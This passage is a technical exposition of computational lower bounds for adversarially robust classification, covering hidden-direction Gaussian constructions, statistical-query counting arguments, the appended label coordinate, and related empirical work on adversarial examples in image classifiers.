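The classifier outputs 0 if the input is nearer to T₀ than to T₁, and 1 otherwise. If an adversary moves an input in T₀ by less than half the distance between the two sets, the input is still nearer to T₀ and the output does not change. The classifier is therefore robust at a radius of 0.52 with an error of 0.4 per cent, compared with a radius of 0.11 and an error of 1.2 per cent for one direction. This guarantee is cautious, because an adversary has to move a point by about 1.75 to change the output if every hidden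 coordinate is exactly on a centre. Moves perpendicular to the hidden subspace do not change the output.

With k = 100, the guaranteed radius doubles to about 1, and the chance that a point falls outside its set drops below one in ten million. In general, each hidden direction gives a gap of order 1/√m, and k directions together give a gap of order √(k/m), while the error falls exponentially in k·m. Extra directions also give a learner more to find, and the lower bound holds only if k is at most about m·(log d/log m), so the robust radius in the theorem grows only about as fast as √(log d).

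Once the directions are known, an ordinary laptop can run this classifier in well under a millisecond at d = 10,000 and k = 25. Computing the hidden coordinates takes 25 inner products, or 250,000 multiplications. The squared distance from the input to T₀ is then the sum of the 23 smallest squared distances from a hidden coordinate to S₀, and the same holds for T₁ and S₁. Unlike in the pseudorandom-generator example, the only obstacle is finding u₁, …, u_k.

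So far, that obstacle blocks ordinary classification as much as robust classification, since no other feature separates the classes. Bubeck and colleagues later add a label coordinate that makes ordinary classification trivial.

### Why the small example is still easy

Two points against three are enough to show the geometry, but they do not make the direction hard to find. The fourth moment of class 0 is 1.04 along v, and along a direction with overlap t it is 3 − 1.96t⁴. A learner can look for the direction in which this number is smallest. Trying random directions one at a time would be hopeless, because at an overlap of 0.01 the fourth moment differs from 3 by only 0.00000002. But the learner doesn't have to guess. For every pair of coordinates i and j, it can average

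(‖x‖² − d − 2)·x_i·x_j

over the samples of class 0. In a standard Gaussian cloud this average is zero. In class 0 it is −1.96·v_i·v_j, where v_i and v_j are the coordinates of the hidden direction. The table of all d² averages therefore determines v up to its sign, which doesn't matter because the layers are symmetric. At d = 10,000 the table has 100 million entries, half of them duplicates, and standard linear algebra extracts v from it. The averages must be precise, but the number of samples they take is polynomial in d.

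Even if 25 directions are hidden, the same table reveals the 25-dimensional subspace they span. Within that subspace, the fourth moment along a unit vector whose overlaps with the hidden directions are t₁, …, t₂₅ is 3 − 1.96(t₁⁴ + … + t₂₅⁴). This is 2.92 for a vector spread equally over all 25 directions and reaches its minimum of 1.04 only at the hidden directions, so a search in 25 dimensions finds them one by one. For two pancakes, Diakonikolas and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm that Brubaker and Vempala published in 2008.

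If A first differs from the Gaussian at moment j, a learner can compare the averages of all products of j coordinates, which takes roughly d^j queries. For ten points against eleven, class 0 first differs from the Gaussian at the 20th moment. At d = 10,000, there would be about 10^80 averages to compare, before removing duplicates. That is infeasible in practice, but d^20 is still polynomial in d, so no fixed number of points can give an exponential lower bound. The number of matched moments has to grow with the dimension.

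The more recent *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) gives this trade-off in samples. It reports that efficient statistical-query tests fail below roughly d^(m/2) samples when the distribution matches m moments. At d = 10,000, ignoring constants, this threshold is a million samples for m = 3, an ordinary dataset size, and 10^38 for m = 19.

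Useful values of m also have an upper limit. A learner can always search about 2^(O(d)) directions, at least one of which lies close to v, by projecting the data onto each and testing whether the result looks Gaussian. If m were close to d, a lower bound of d^m would be about 2^(d·log d), which is more than this search takes, so the bound could not hold. Diakonikolas and colleagues give this as the reason that lower bounds for hidden directions assume m is at most a small power of d. Bubeck and colleagues choose an m in that range that grows without limit but stays far below d.

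## Why statistical queries cannot find the hidden directions

A statistical query reveals something about the hidden direction only if its average over the data differs from its average over a standard Gaussian by more than the tolerance τ. Otherwise, the oracle may return the Gaussian average, and the learner finds out nothing. The lower bound holds because, for any single query, the difference exceeds τ for only a tiny share of the possible directions. The proof is short for one hidden direction. It follows the same outline for k directions, but one estimate becomes much harder.

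### Pairwise correlation

Let G_d be the density of the standard Gaussian in d dimensions and P the density of another distribution. The quantity P/G_d − 1, here called the deviation of P, gives the relative excess of P over the Gaussian at each point. For every query h,

(average of h over P) − (average of h over the Gaussian) = Gaussian average of h·(P/G_d − 1),

because a factor P/G_d inside a Gaussian average turns it into an average over P. The pairwise correlation of two distributions P and Q, relative to the Gaussian, is the Gaussian average of the product of their deviations:

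χ(P, Q) = ∫ P(x)·Q(x)/G_d(x) dx − 1.

Feldman and colleagues use this measure for arbitrary distributions. It generalises a 1994 idea from Blum and colleagues, who compared labelling functions on a fixed input distribution.

Two loaded four-sided dice illustrate pairwise correlation relative to a fair die. Die P gives the faces probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and die Q gives them 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Their relative deviations from the fair die are (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2). The pairwise correlation is the average product of these deviations over the four faces, which is zero. The query "is it face 1 or 2?" averages 0.6 under P and 0.5 under the fair die, so it detects P. It also averages 0.5 under Q, so it cannot detect Q.

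The correlation of a distribution with itself is its chi-squared distance χ² from the reference, which is 0.04 for both dice. If we treat deviations from the reference as vectors, the pairwise correlation is their inner product and χ² is the squared length.

### One hidden direction

Let P_v and P_w hide the same one-dimensional distribution A along the unit vectors v and w, whose inner product is t. In the ratio P_v/G_d, the Gaussian factors for all directions perpendicular to v cancel, leaving A(v·x)/G(v·x), where G is the one-dimensional Gaussian density. With a = A/G − 1, y = v·x and z = w·x, the d-dimensional correlation is therefore the average of a(y)·a(z) over just two standard Gaussian variables, y and z, whose own correlation is t.

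The next step expands a in Hermite polynomials. Dividing He_i by √(i!) gives polynomials he_i whose squares have Gaussian average 1, while products of two different ones average to zero. Then

a(y) = Σ a_i·he_i(y), where a_i for i ≥ 1 is the average of he_i over A.

Since he_i has degree i and averages zero under the Gaussian, a_i is zero whenever A matches the Gaussian's first i moments. So if A matches the first m moments, the sum starts at i = m + 1. The sum of all the a_i² is the chi-squared distance of A from the Gaussian. The expansion requires this distance to be finite, which is one reason for the blur.

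It remains to average he_i(y)·he_j(z). The Hermite polynomials satisfy

e^(sy − s²/2) = Σ s^i·He_i(y)/i!

for every number s. Multiply this by the same identity for z with another number r. The sum sy + rz is Gaussian with variance s² + r² + 2srt, so the average of the left side is e^(srt). The series for e^(srt) contains only equal powers of s and r, and the coefficient of s^i·r^i is t^i/i!. On the other side, that coefficient is the average of He_i(y)·He_i(z) divided by (i!)². The average of he_i(y)·he_j(z) is therefore t^i when i = j and zero otherwise, which gives

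χ(P_v, P_w) = Σ a_i²·t^i, summed over i > m.

Every power of t in this sum is at least m + 1 and t is at most 1 in size, so

|χ(P_v, P_w)| ≤ |t|^(m+1)·χ².

Diakonikolas and colleagues reach the same bound with a slightly different argument. They show that the i-th Hermite component of A shrinks by a factor of t^i in the histogram of P_v along w.

In the two-point example, the first nonzero coefficient is a₄. He₄(x) = x⁴ − 6x² + 3 equals −2 at both −1 and +1, so a₄² = 4/24 = 1/6 and the leading term is t⁴/6. At t = 0.01, the typical overlap in 10,000 dimensions, the correlation is about 1.7 × 10^(−9). Blurring the points with σ = 0.1 multiplies a_i² by 0.99^i. This barely changes the correlation but makes χ² finite, at about 4.8. The general bound t⁴·χ² is then 4.8 × 10^(−8), roughly thirty times the actual correlation.

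Using more points makes the leading term much smaller. For the n roots of He_n, the first nonzero coefficient after a_0 is a_2n, which can be found without computing the roots. The polynomial He_n² is zero at every root, and it equals He_2n plus the constant n! plus Hermite polynomials of degrees between 1 and 2n − 1, which all average to zero over the roots. The average of He_2n is therefore −n!, so a_2n² = (n!)²/(2n)!. This is 1/6 for two points, 1/20 for three and 1/184,756 for ten. With ten points and t = 0.01, the leading term is about 5 × 10^(−46).

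By the same expansion, the chi-squared distance between the histogram of P_v along w and the Gaussian is the sum of a_i²·t^(2i). For the two-point example at t = 0.01, this distance is about 1.6 × 10^(−17), so detecting the difference takes more than 10^16 samples.

### Exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions

In 10,000 dimensions, at most 10,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. A learner could test that many one by one, so the proof needs far more candidates. Allowing small overlaps between the directions makes a much larger set possible.

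For two random unit vectors in d dimensions with inner product t, the probability that |t| exceeds s is at most 2e^(−ds²/2). N random vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with |t| > s is at most N²·e^(−ds²/2). If N is below e^(ds²/4), this number is less than 1, so some choice of N vectors has no such pair. With d = 10,000, this allows about e^25, or 70 billion, directions for s = 0.1, and about e^100, or 3 × 10^43, for s = 0.2.

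Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for any constant c between 0 and 1/2, there are at least 2^(Ω(d^c)) directions with pairwise overlaps of at most order d^(c−1/2). (Ω(·) means "at least a constant times", O(·) means "at most a constant times" and Θ(·) means both.) A larger c gives more directions but allows larger overlaps between them.

### How many directions one query can reveal

Fix N such directions, and let κ be the largest correlation between two different ones. Take any query h with values between 0 and 1, and let B be the set of directions that h can reveal, meaning those v for which the average of h over P_v differs from its Gaussian average by more than τ.

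Let f_v be the deviation of P_v, and let F be the sum of f_v over all v in B, with a minus sign wherever h averages less on P_v than on the Gaussian. The Gaussian average of h·F adds up |B| differences, each larger than τ, so it exceeds |B|·τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most the average of h² times the average of F². The first of these is at most 1. The second is a sum of pairwise correlations, with |B| terms equal to χ² and |B|(|B| − 1) terms no larger than κ. Together,

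|B|²·τ² < |B|·χ² + |B|(|B| − 1)·κ.

Dividing by |B| and rearranging gives, whenever τ² is larger than κ,

|B| < (χ² − κ)/(τ² − κ).

If the deviations were exactly perpendicular, κ would be zero and the bound would be χ²/τ², because a vector of limited length cannot have a large component along many perpendicular axes. Feldman and colleagues adapted the argument from Szörényi and obtained a lower bound of N(τ² − κ)/(χ² − κ) queries. This pairwise version is enough for hidden directions, but their main application, finding a planted group of fully connected points in a random graph, needed a finer version that averages correlations over large sets of distributions.

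In the classification task, each query returns an average for both classes, so the two bounds add. In the example of two points against three, with σ = 0.1 and the 70 billion directions whose overlaps are at most 0.1, class 0 has χ² ≈ 4.8 and κ ≈ 1.6 × 10^(−5), while class 1 has χ² ≈ 3.9 and negligible κ. At τ = 0.01, one query can reveal at most about 58,000 directions through class 0 and 39,000 through class 1, so a learner that has to succeed for every direction needs at least 740,000 queries. At τ = 0.004, however, τ² falls just below κ and the argument gives no bound. A learner with moderately precise answers can solve this example using the fourth-moment table.

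The problem is much harder when the classes have ten and eleven points. With σ = 0.03, both classes have χ² ≈ 8. Among the 3 × 10^43 directions with overlaps of at most 0.2, κ is at most 0.2^20·χ², or about 10^(−13). Even at τ = 10^(−6), which takes about a trillion samples per query, one query can reveal at most 2 × 10^13 directions, so the learner needs more than 10^30 queries.

### From distinguishing to learning

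The argument so far shows that queries rarely distinguish the data from a plain Gaussian. A learner, however, must output a classifier. The two tasks are connected because a classifier is a bounded function of the input, so it can serve as a query.

A deterministic learner may choose later queries based on earlier answers. But if each query is answered with its Gaussian average, the answers contain no information about the hidden direction, so the learner asks the same q queries and outputs the same classifier f whatever the direction is. These answers are valid for every direction that none of the q queries can reveal, so the learner would output f for all of those directions.

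Suppose that f is right on at least 99 per cent of each class for some direction. Its average is then at most 0.01 on class 0 and at least 0.99 on class 1. These averages are at least 0.98 apart, so the Gaussian average of f differs from one of them by at least 0.49. The counting bound with 0.49 in place of τ limits the number of such directions. For two points against three, f can be this accurate for at most 36 of the 70 billion directions. For every other direction, the learner fails unless one of its q queries reveals the direction.

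Random choices help a learner by at most a constant factor. If a randomized learner succeeds with probability 2/3 on every direction, then some fixed outcome of its random choices succeeds on at least two thirds of the directions, and the same counting argument applies to those directions.

The same argument covers classifiers that are barely better than chance. If f is right with probability at least 1/2 + α on each class, its averages on the two classes differ by at least 2α, so at least one of them is α or more away from the Gaussian average. With ten points against eleven and α = 0.01, a single classifier can be this accurate for at most about 160,000 of the 3 × 10^43 directions. The same limit applies to robust classifiers, because robust error includes every ordinary mistake.

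Diakonikolas and colleagues wanted the learner to estimate the whole distribution, so their last step differs. They require P_v and P_w to be far apart in total variation distance whenever v and w are nearly perpendicular, so one estimate can be close to at most one of the N distributions. Their general result combines this with the packing to show that, with c = 1/4 and d large enough compared with m, a learner needs at least 2^(Ω(d^(1/8))) queries unless it makes queries with tolerance below about d^(−(m+1)/8)·√χ². Simulating one query that precise takes on the order of d^((m+1)/4)/χ² samples.

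### Several hidden directions

The classification task gets its robust radius by hiding the same one-dimensional pair in k directions, so the correlation bound has to cover hidden subspaces. The overlap t between two subspaces is the length of the longest projection of a unit vector in one onto the other.

The correlation of a k-direction distribution with itself is its chi-squared distance. The k positions are independent, so the factors 1 + χ² multiply and the distance is (1 + χ²)^k − 1. For the two-point class with 25 directions, this is 5.8^25, or about 10^19. Bubeck and colleagues bound it by m^(O(k)), because with their blur of σ = 1/m the ratio A/G is at most a fixed power of m.

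The calculation is harder for two subspaces than for two single directions. With one hidden direction, a single number t describes how v and w are related, and the calculation depends only on the joint distribution of two Gaussian variables. With k directions, there are 2k variables and k² overlaps, and each density is a product of k factors. Bubeck and colleagues write that the 2017 proof is tailored to one direction. They replace it with a Taylor expansion, which is less precise but works for many directions.

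The case k = 1 shows how the expansion works. Split w into a part along v, of length t, and a perpendicular part w′. Then w·x = w′·x + t·(v·x), where the second term is small. Expanding a(w·x) around w′·x gives terms of the form

a^(l)(w′·x)·t^l·(v·x)^l/l!,

where a^(l) is the l-th derivative. The correlation is the average of a(v·x) times this sum. Since w′·x and v·x are independent, each term contains the Gaussian average of a(g)·g^l as a factor. That average is the l-th moment of A minus the l-th moment of the Gaussian, which is zero for every l up to m. All the terms up to order m therefore vanish, and only the remainder of order t^(m+1) is left. This is the same power of t as in the Hermite calculation.

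For k directions, let u₁, …, u_k and v₁, …, v_k be the two sets of hidden directions. The proof multiplies out the product of all the factors 1 + a(u_i·x) and 1 + a(v_i·x). Each resulting term picks a set S of directions from the first subspace and a set T from the second, and contributes the average of

(product of a(u_i·x) for i in S) × (product of a(v_i·x) for i in T).

If only one of the sets is empty, the average is zero, because the remaining factors are independent and each averages to zero. If both are empty, the term is 1, and the −1 in the definition of the correlation cancels it.

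Now suppose that both sets are non-empty and, swapping the two subspaces if necessary, that S is at least as large as T. The proof splits each v_i into a part inside the first subspace, of length at most t, and a part perpendicular to it, and expands a(v_i·x) around the perpendicular position up to order m. The derivatives depend only on the perpendicular part of x, which is independent of the positions u₁·x, …, u_k·x. The rest is a polynomial in those positions.

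Any term of the expansion in which no factor uses its remainder is zero. Each of the |T| factors contributes a power of at most m, so the total power is at most m·|T|, which is no more than m·|S|. Some direction u_j in S must therefore appear with a power of at most m, since otherwise the total would exceed m·|S|. The factor for u_j is the Gaussian average of a(g)·g^l for some l up to m, which is zero.

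Every surviving term contains at least one remainder, and with it at least m + 1 factors of size t. Other quantities can make these terms larger. The l-th derivative of a can be as large as m^(O(l+1)), since narrow bumps have steep sides, and the projection of x onto the first subspace has length of about √k. The proof assumes that t·k·m^C is at most d^(−Ω(1)) for a suitable constant C, so that each factor of t still gains a power of d. There are at most 4^k choices of S and T and at most (m + 2)^k combinations of Taylor orders. Together, the bounds are:

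- m^(O(k)) for the correlation of a distribution with itself.
- m^(O(k))·d^(−Ω(m)) for the correlation between two different subspaces.

Each additional hidden direction makes both bounds worse, while each additional matched moment improves the second.

The Hermite calculation can also be extended, which provides an independent check. Group the products of Hermite polynomials in the k positions by total degree. The groups of degree 1 to m vanish for the k-direction distribution, groups of different degree have zero correlation, and the group of degree i shrinks by a factor of at least t^i. The correlation between two subspaces is therefore at most

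t^(m+1)·((1 + χ²)^k − 1),

which has the same form as the Taylor bound, with no hidden constants.

Under this formula, the bound weakens quickly as directions are added. Two random 25-dimensional subspaces of a 10,000-dimensional space have an overlap of about 0.1. For the ten-point class with σ = 0.03, 1 + χ² is about 9.2, so the bound is 10^(−20) × 9.2^25, or about 10^4, which is too large to be useful for any tolerance between 0 and 1. At this overlap, the bound falls below 1 only for 20 directions or fewer. The true correlation may be much smaller, but the proof cannot use that.

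### Choosing the parameters

The packing argument also works for subspaces. Bubeck and colleagues draw random k-dimensional subspaces and show that, when k is at most a small power of d, there is a family of 2^(d^Θ(1)) subspaces with pairwise overlaps of at most d^(−0.49). The counting argument then gives a lower bound of

(number of subspaces) × (τ² − m^(O(k))·d^(−Ω(m))) / m^(O(k))

queries. Two conditions make this large. The first is that

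m·log d > C·k·log m

for a sufficiently large constant C, so that the d^(−Ω(m)) from the matched moments outweighs the m^(O(k)) from the extra directions. The tolerance can then be as small as m^(−Θ(k)). The second condition is that m^(O(k)) stays far below the number of subspaces, which holds if m and k are small powers of d.

The robust radius is of order √(k/m), so the best k is the largest that the first condition allows, which is a small constant times m·log d/log m. This gives a radius of order √(log d/log m). Because the radius depends on m only through log m, a larger radius requires a much smaller m.

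Bubeck and colleagues set m = d^Θ(γ) for a constant γ below 1/10, which makes log d/log m a constant of order 1/γ and the radius of order 1/√γ. To let the radius grow with d, γ has to shrink as d grows, and the tolerance covered by the bound becomes less extreme:

| Robust radius, up to a constant factor | Matched moments m | Tolerance the bound covers | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√γ | d^Θ(γ) | down to 2^(−d^Ω(γ)) | 2^(d^Ω(1)) |
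| 2/√γ | d^Θ(γ/4) | down to 2^(−d^Ω(γ/4)) | 2^(d^Ω(1)) |
| (log d)^(1/2−c), for a small constant c | 2^((log d)^Θ(c)) | down to 2^(−2^((log d)^Ω(c))) | 2^(d^Ω(1)) |
| √(log d), not covered by the theorem | a constant | down to d^(−Ω(1)) | 2^(d^Ω(1)) |

Doubling the radius divides the exponent of d in m by four. In the third row, m grows faster than any power of log d but more slowly than any power of d, so the tolerance still shrinks faster than 1/d^j for every fixed j, and no polynomial number of samples can achieve it. The fourth row applies the same formulas at the point where m stops growing. The bound then covers only tolerances down to some fixed power of 1/d, which polynomially many samples can achieve.

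The formal theorem uses the first row. The length of the data, the O(d) samples for an error of 0.01 and the easy non-robust classifier are as described earlier. The formal version makes the other two properties precise. For all sufficiently small ρ and γ, where ρ is the gap between the two values of the label coordinate, there is a family of 2^(d^O(1)) pairs of distributions on d-dimensional space such that:

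- Every pair has a classifier with robust radius Ω(√(1/γ)) and error at most 2^(−d^Ω(γ)).
- For every robust radius ε above ρ, learning an (ε, 0.01)-robust classifier takes at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) statistical queries, even at tolerance 2^(−d^Ω(γ)).

### Constants the theorem leaves open

The theorem is asymptotic in d, and its parameter choices give little information about any particular d. It does not specify the exponents hidden in d^Ω(1) and d^Ω(γ), the constant in front of the radius, the constant C in the parameter condition, or the dimension at which the bound starts to apply.

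If every hidden constant is 1, γ = 0.1 gives a radius of about 3.2 and m = d^0.1 matched moments, which is only about 2.5 at d = 10,000 and 10 at d = 10^10. With the radius of (log d)^0.49 in the 2019 version of the paper by Bubeck and colleagues, m = e^((log d)^0.02) grows even more slowly and is still only about 3 at d = 10^100.

The packing has the same problem. With overlaps of d^(−0.49), the logarithm of the number of subspaces is at most of order d^0.02/k, and d^0.02 is only 1.2 at d = 10,000. This is easy to improve, because the proof only needs overlaps of d^(−Ω(1)) after the factors of k and m. With overlaps of d^(−1/4), the logarithm is of order √d/k, or 100/k at d = 10,000 before constants. In the one-direction example with ten points against eleven, a learner needs more than 10^30 queries at that dimension, so the method can give strong bounds at realistic sizes. But that example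 has a robust radius below 0.2, and for the larger radii that need many hidden directions, the published proof gives no dimension at which the bound takes effect.

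## The extra coordinate that reveals the label

Learning to classify the hidden-direction pair is intractable for a statistical-query learner, even when the classifier doesn't have to be robust. Neural networks, by contrast, fail only under small perturbations. To reproduce the neural networks' behavior, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate to the data. An input y from class 0 becomes (0, y), and an input y from class 1 becomes (ρ, y), where the label gap ρ is a small positive number.

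The linear rule "answer 1 if the first coordinate exceeds ρ/2" now makes no mistakes. The same rule works for every hidden subspace, so a learner that knows the family needs no data. Standard methods also find such a rule. Every other coordinate averages zero in both classes, so the class averages differ by exactly (ρ, 0, …, 0), and a linear support vector machine or logistic regression can separate the classes. The perceptron, which adjusts a linear rule after each mistake, makes at most about 4d/ρ² mistakes, or 4 million when d = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1.

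An adversary defeats this rule by changing the first coordinate by slightly more than ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, that is a change of about 0.05 to an input of length 100. A perturbation of size ρ can give a class 1 input the same first coordinate as a class 0 input, which removes the cue entirely.

A robust classifier still exists, because the majority rule from the hidden-direction construction can ignore the new coordinate. A perturbation changes y by at most the perturbation's length, so the robust radius and the error stay the same, and on the order of d samples still determine the classifier.

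### Turning a robust classifier into an ordinary one

Let f be an (ε, δ)-robust classifier for the new task, with ε at least ρ, and define g(y) = f(0, y). Then g classifies the original hidden-direction pair with error at most δ on each class:

- If y comes from class 0, then (0, y) is a class 0 input of the new task. The classifier f errs on at most a fraction δ of these inputs, so g does too.
- If y comes from class 1, the new task contains (ρ, y), and (0, y) is at distance ρ from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, f answers 1 at every point within ε of (ρ, y). One of those points is (0, y), so g(y) = 1.

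The classifier g is also robust on the original pair at radius √(ε² − ρ²), because (0, y + z) lies within ε of (ρ, y) whenever the length of z is at most this radius. With ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.49, so almost no robustness is lost.

A learner for the old task can also simulate each query on the new task with two queries of its own at the same tolerance. The average of a query h over the new class 0 is the average of h(0, y) over the old class 0, and its average over the new class 1 is the average of h(ρ, y) over the old class 1. Both h(0, ·) and h(ρ, ·) are valid queries on the old task. Each returns one average per class, and the learner keeps the class 0 average from the first and the class 1 average from the second. If q queries were enough for the new task, 2q would be enough for the old one, so an exponential lower bound also holds for the new task.

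Applying the counting argument directly removes even the factor of two, because the argument bounds the number of directions that a query reveals through each class separately. For two points against three, the bound of 740,000 queries at τ = 0.01 therefore holds unchanged for robust learning with the extra coordinate.

The reduction also works outside the statistical-query model. A learner with samples can prepend 0 or ρ to each one, run any robust learning algorithm on the result, and fix the first input of the returned classifier at 0. The 2019 version of the paper by Bubeck and colleagues uses the same technique in a task based on cryptography.

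### Radii smaller than the label gap

Bubeck and colleagues state the hardness result for robust radii above ρ. Setting g(y) = f(ρ/2, y) instead extends it to every radius of at least ρ/2. The point (ρ/2, y) is at distance ρ/2 from both (0, y) and (ρ, y), so a classifier that is robust at that radius must label it correctly whichever class y came from.

A learner needs no data when perturbations are shorter than ρ/2. Every input is exactly ρ/2 from the boundary of the linear rule, so these perturbations cannot change the rule's answer, and its robust error is zero. When perturbations can have length ρ/2 or more, no efficient statistical-query learner gets the robust error on both classes noticeably below one half.

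No single task is hard at every radius. The theorem covers an arbitrarily small ε because ρ can be chosen after ε. A smaller ρ does not change the lower bound, but it weakens the cue in the extra coordinate, and the perceptron's mistake bound grows as 1/ρ².

### Limiting the change to each coordinate

Attacks on image classifiers usually limit the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the perturbation. The original coordinates are poorly suited to this limit, because an adversary who may change each of 10,000 coordinates by 0.1 can produce a perturbation of length 10, while the theorem gives a robust radius of about 3 at this dimension.

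Bubeck and colleagues solve this by multiplying every input by a D × D Hadamard matrix H, where D is the number of coordinates including the label coordinate. A Hadamard matrix has entries 1 and −1 and perpendicular columns. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Hadamard matrices exist for every D that is a power of two, and multiplying by one stretches every vector by a factor of √D.

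The robust classifier for the new data undoes H and then applies the old classifier. If an adversary changes each coordinate by at most ε, the perturbation has length at most ε√D, and undoing H shrinks that length to at most ε. So if the old classifier is robust to perturbations of length up to ε, the new one is robust to changes of up to ε in every coordinate.

The hardness result also requires that the adversary can erase the cue within the new limit. Moving from (ρ, y) to (0, y) changes the transformed input by ρ times the first column of H. Every entry of that column is 1 or −1, so each coordinate changes by exactly ρ. A random rotation stretched by √D would preserve the robust classifier equally well, but the largest entry of its first column would be about 4 at D = 16,384, so the adversary would need a limit about four times as large.

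The transformed coordinates are sums of D terms, so their typical size is √D, or 128 at D = 16,384, and the largest is of order √(D log D). With ρ = 0.1, the class averages differ by only 0.1 in each coordinate, so a single coordinate gives little information about the class. But if a learner multiplies each coordinate by the matching sign in the first column, adds the results and divides by D, the contributions of y cancel and exactly 0 or ρ remains. A linear rule therefore still makes no mistakes, even though the cue is now spread over the whole input.

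### The objection that the hardness is borrowed

All the difficulty in this task was present before the label coordinate was added. The robustness requirement only prevents the learner from using that coordinate, so a critic can say that any intractable classification problem would have worked just as well with a similar coordinate that small perturbations can corrupt.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) proved something close to this in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, although they offered it as a simpler proof of hardness rather than as a criticism. They start from any set of labelling rules on n-bit strings that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, then repeat each bit 2k + 1 times and append the correct label as a final bit. For n = 100 and k = 3, each new string has 701 bits.

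Ordinary learning is now trivial, because the last bit is the label. A classifier that takes the majority vote in each block and applies the original rule stays correct when any k bits are flipped. But a learner that finds a robust classifier has solved the original problem, because a robust classifier must be correct whatever the last bit is.

The argument depends on what counts as the right answer at a perturbed input. Bubeck and colleagues require the classifier to keep the label of the unperturbed input, while Gourdeau and colleagues prefer to compare the classifier with a target function at the perturbed point. Two possible targets, "read the last bit" and "decode the string and apply the rule", always agree on unperturbed data. But if the target were "read the last bit", a classifier that reads the last bit would have zero robust error under their definition. Gourdeau and colleagues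 therefore choose "decode the string and apply the rule" as the target, and their theorem then holds under both definitions.

The objection applies within the statistical-query model too. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones among a secret set of bits is odd, and Kearns showed that statistical-query algorithms cannot learn these functions efficiently. With repeated bits and an appended label, parities give a gap between ordinary and robust learning without any Hermite polynomials. The weakness of this shortcut is that Gaussian elimination easily finds the secret set from samples. Bubeck and colleagues believe that no efficient algorithm of any kind solves the hidden-direction pair, so their construction is worth the extra work only if they are right.

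One defence of the construction is that the cue makes it an example of adversarial vulnerability, since otherwise an efficient learner would have no accurate classifier for an adversary to attack. The cue gives the learner perfect ordinary accuracy, but the learner still fails under tiny perturbations. Bubeck and colleagues set out to show that this can happen even when a robust classifier exists, and for that purpose the source of the hardness doesn't matter. However, not every intractable problem has a robust classifier. Flipping one secret bit changes a parity, so parities have no robust classifier until the repetition supplies one. In the Gaussian task, the many hidden directions make a robust classifier possible.

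Degwekar and colleagues call the appended label the "BPR trick", after the initials of the 2018 paper's authors, and also give an example without it. Class 0 consists of random codewords of a secret linear code, and class 1 of codewords with every bit flipped. On clean data, linear algebra recovers the code from samples. If an adversary flips a few bits at random, about 10 in a string of 10,000, telling the classes apart becomes a version of learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe to be intractable. The example has no separate cue to delete, and the perturbation itself creates the difficulty. It answers the objection better than the label coordinate does, but unlike the hidden-direction bound, it relies on an unproven conjecture.

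The defence therefore suffices for the claim of possibility. But it gives little reason to think that robustness is hard in general, because the hidden-direction pair would be just as hard without a robustness requirement.

### Predictive but fragile features

The label coordinate resembles a popular account of adversarial examples, in which networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by small perturbations. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) gave an early mathematical version. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability 0.95, and d faint features are Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean slightly above or below zero, depending on the label. With d = 10,000 and means of ±0.04, the average of the faint features is centered four standard deviations from zero, so it predicts the label almost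 perfectly. An adversary who can change each feature by 0.08 can reverse the sign of every faint feature's mean.

No classifier for these data is both very accurate and robust. After the attack, a positive example usually has a positive strong feature and negative faint ones. Clean negative examples have the same combination 5 per cent of the time. A classifier that is right on 99 per cent of negative examples can mislabel at most a fifth of the negative examples with this combination, so it must also mislabel at least four fifths of the attacked positive examples that have it. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 per cent.

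The hidden-direction task has no such conflict, since one classifier can be both almost perfect and robust. The two tasks also differ in computational difficulty. Tsipras and colleagues proved that minimising the worst-case loss over linear classifiers finds the rule that uses only the strong feature. This rule is 95 per cent accurate with or without an attack. In their model the robust signal is easy to find once the learner stops using the faint features, whereas in the hidden-direction task it remains computationally hard to find.

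Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed adversarial examples in standard datasets to fragile but highly predictive features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the 2019 paper's main experiment on CIFAR-10. They altered each training image slightly so that a network assigned it a different, randomly chosen class, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, nearly all the images look mislabelled. A new network trained on them still classified 62.0 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

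The same experiment would work on the task with the label coordinate. Suppose we raise the first coordinate of class 0 inputs to ρ and change their label to 1, and alter class 1 inputs the opposite way. A learner trained on these altered inputs would learn to predict the label from the first coordinate, and would make no mistakes on real data.

In a second version, Crawford and colleagues always used the next class in the list as the new label, so an image's visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 33.4 per cent, which suggests that the network had also learned from the visible content. In the hidden-direction task, misleading content in y would do no harm, because an efficient learner cannot detect it.

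Their results for adversarial training support the same conclusion. The ordinary network classified 94.1 per cent of clean test images correctly, but only 0.7 per cent when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.8 and 61.6 per cent. The 61.6 per cent overstates the network's robustness, because the attacker had to cause one particular wrong classification, which is harder than causing any error. But it is still far above chance, which is about the best that efficient statistical-query learners can achieve on the hidden-direction task once the cue is gone. If computational hardness contributes to the vulnerability of image classifiers, it affects only part of what they could learn.

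Crawford and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples do not use shared features. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and measured how far an adversarial image changed the copies' answers, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes. At the smallest perturbation, 1/255 per pixel, 64.3 per cent of the successful attacks on the ordinary network scored below 0.1, which suggests that they exploited flaws specific to that network. At 8/255, 0.2 per cent did. The label coordinate corresponds only to attacks that also work on other networks, since the same perturbation fools every classifier that relies on it.

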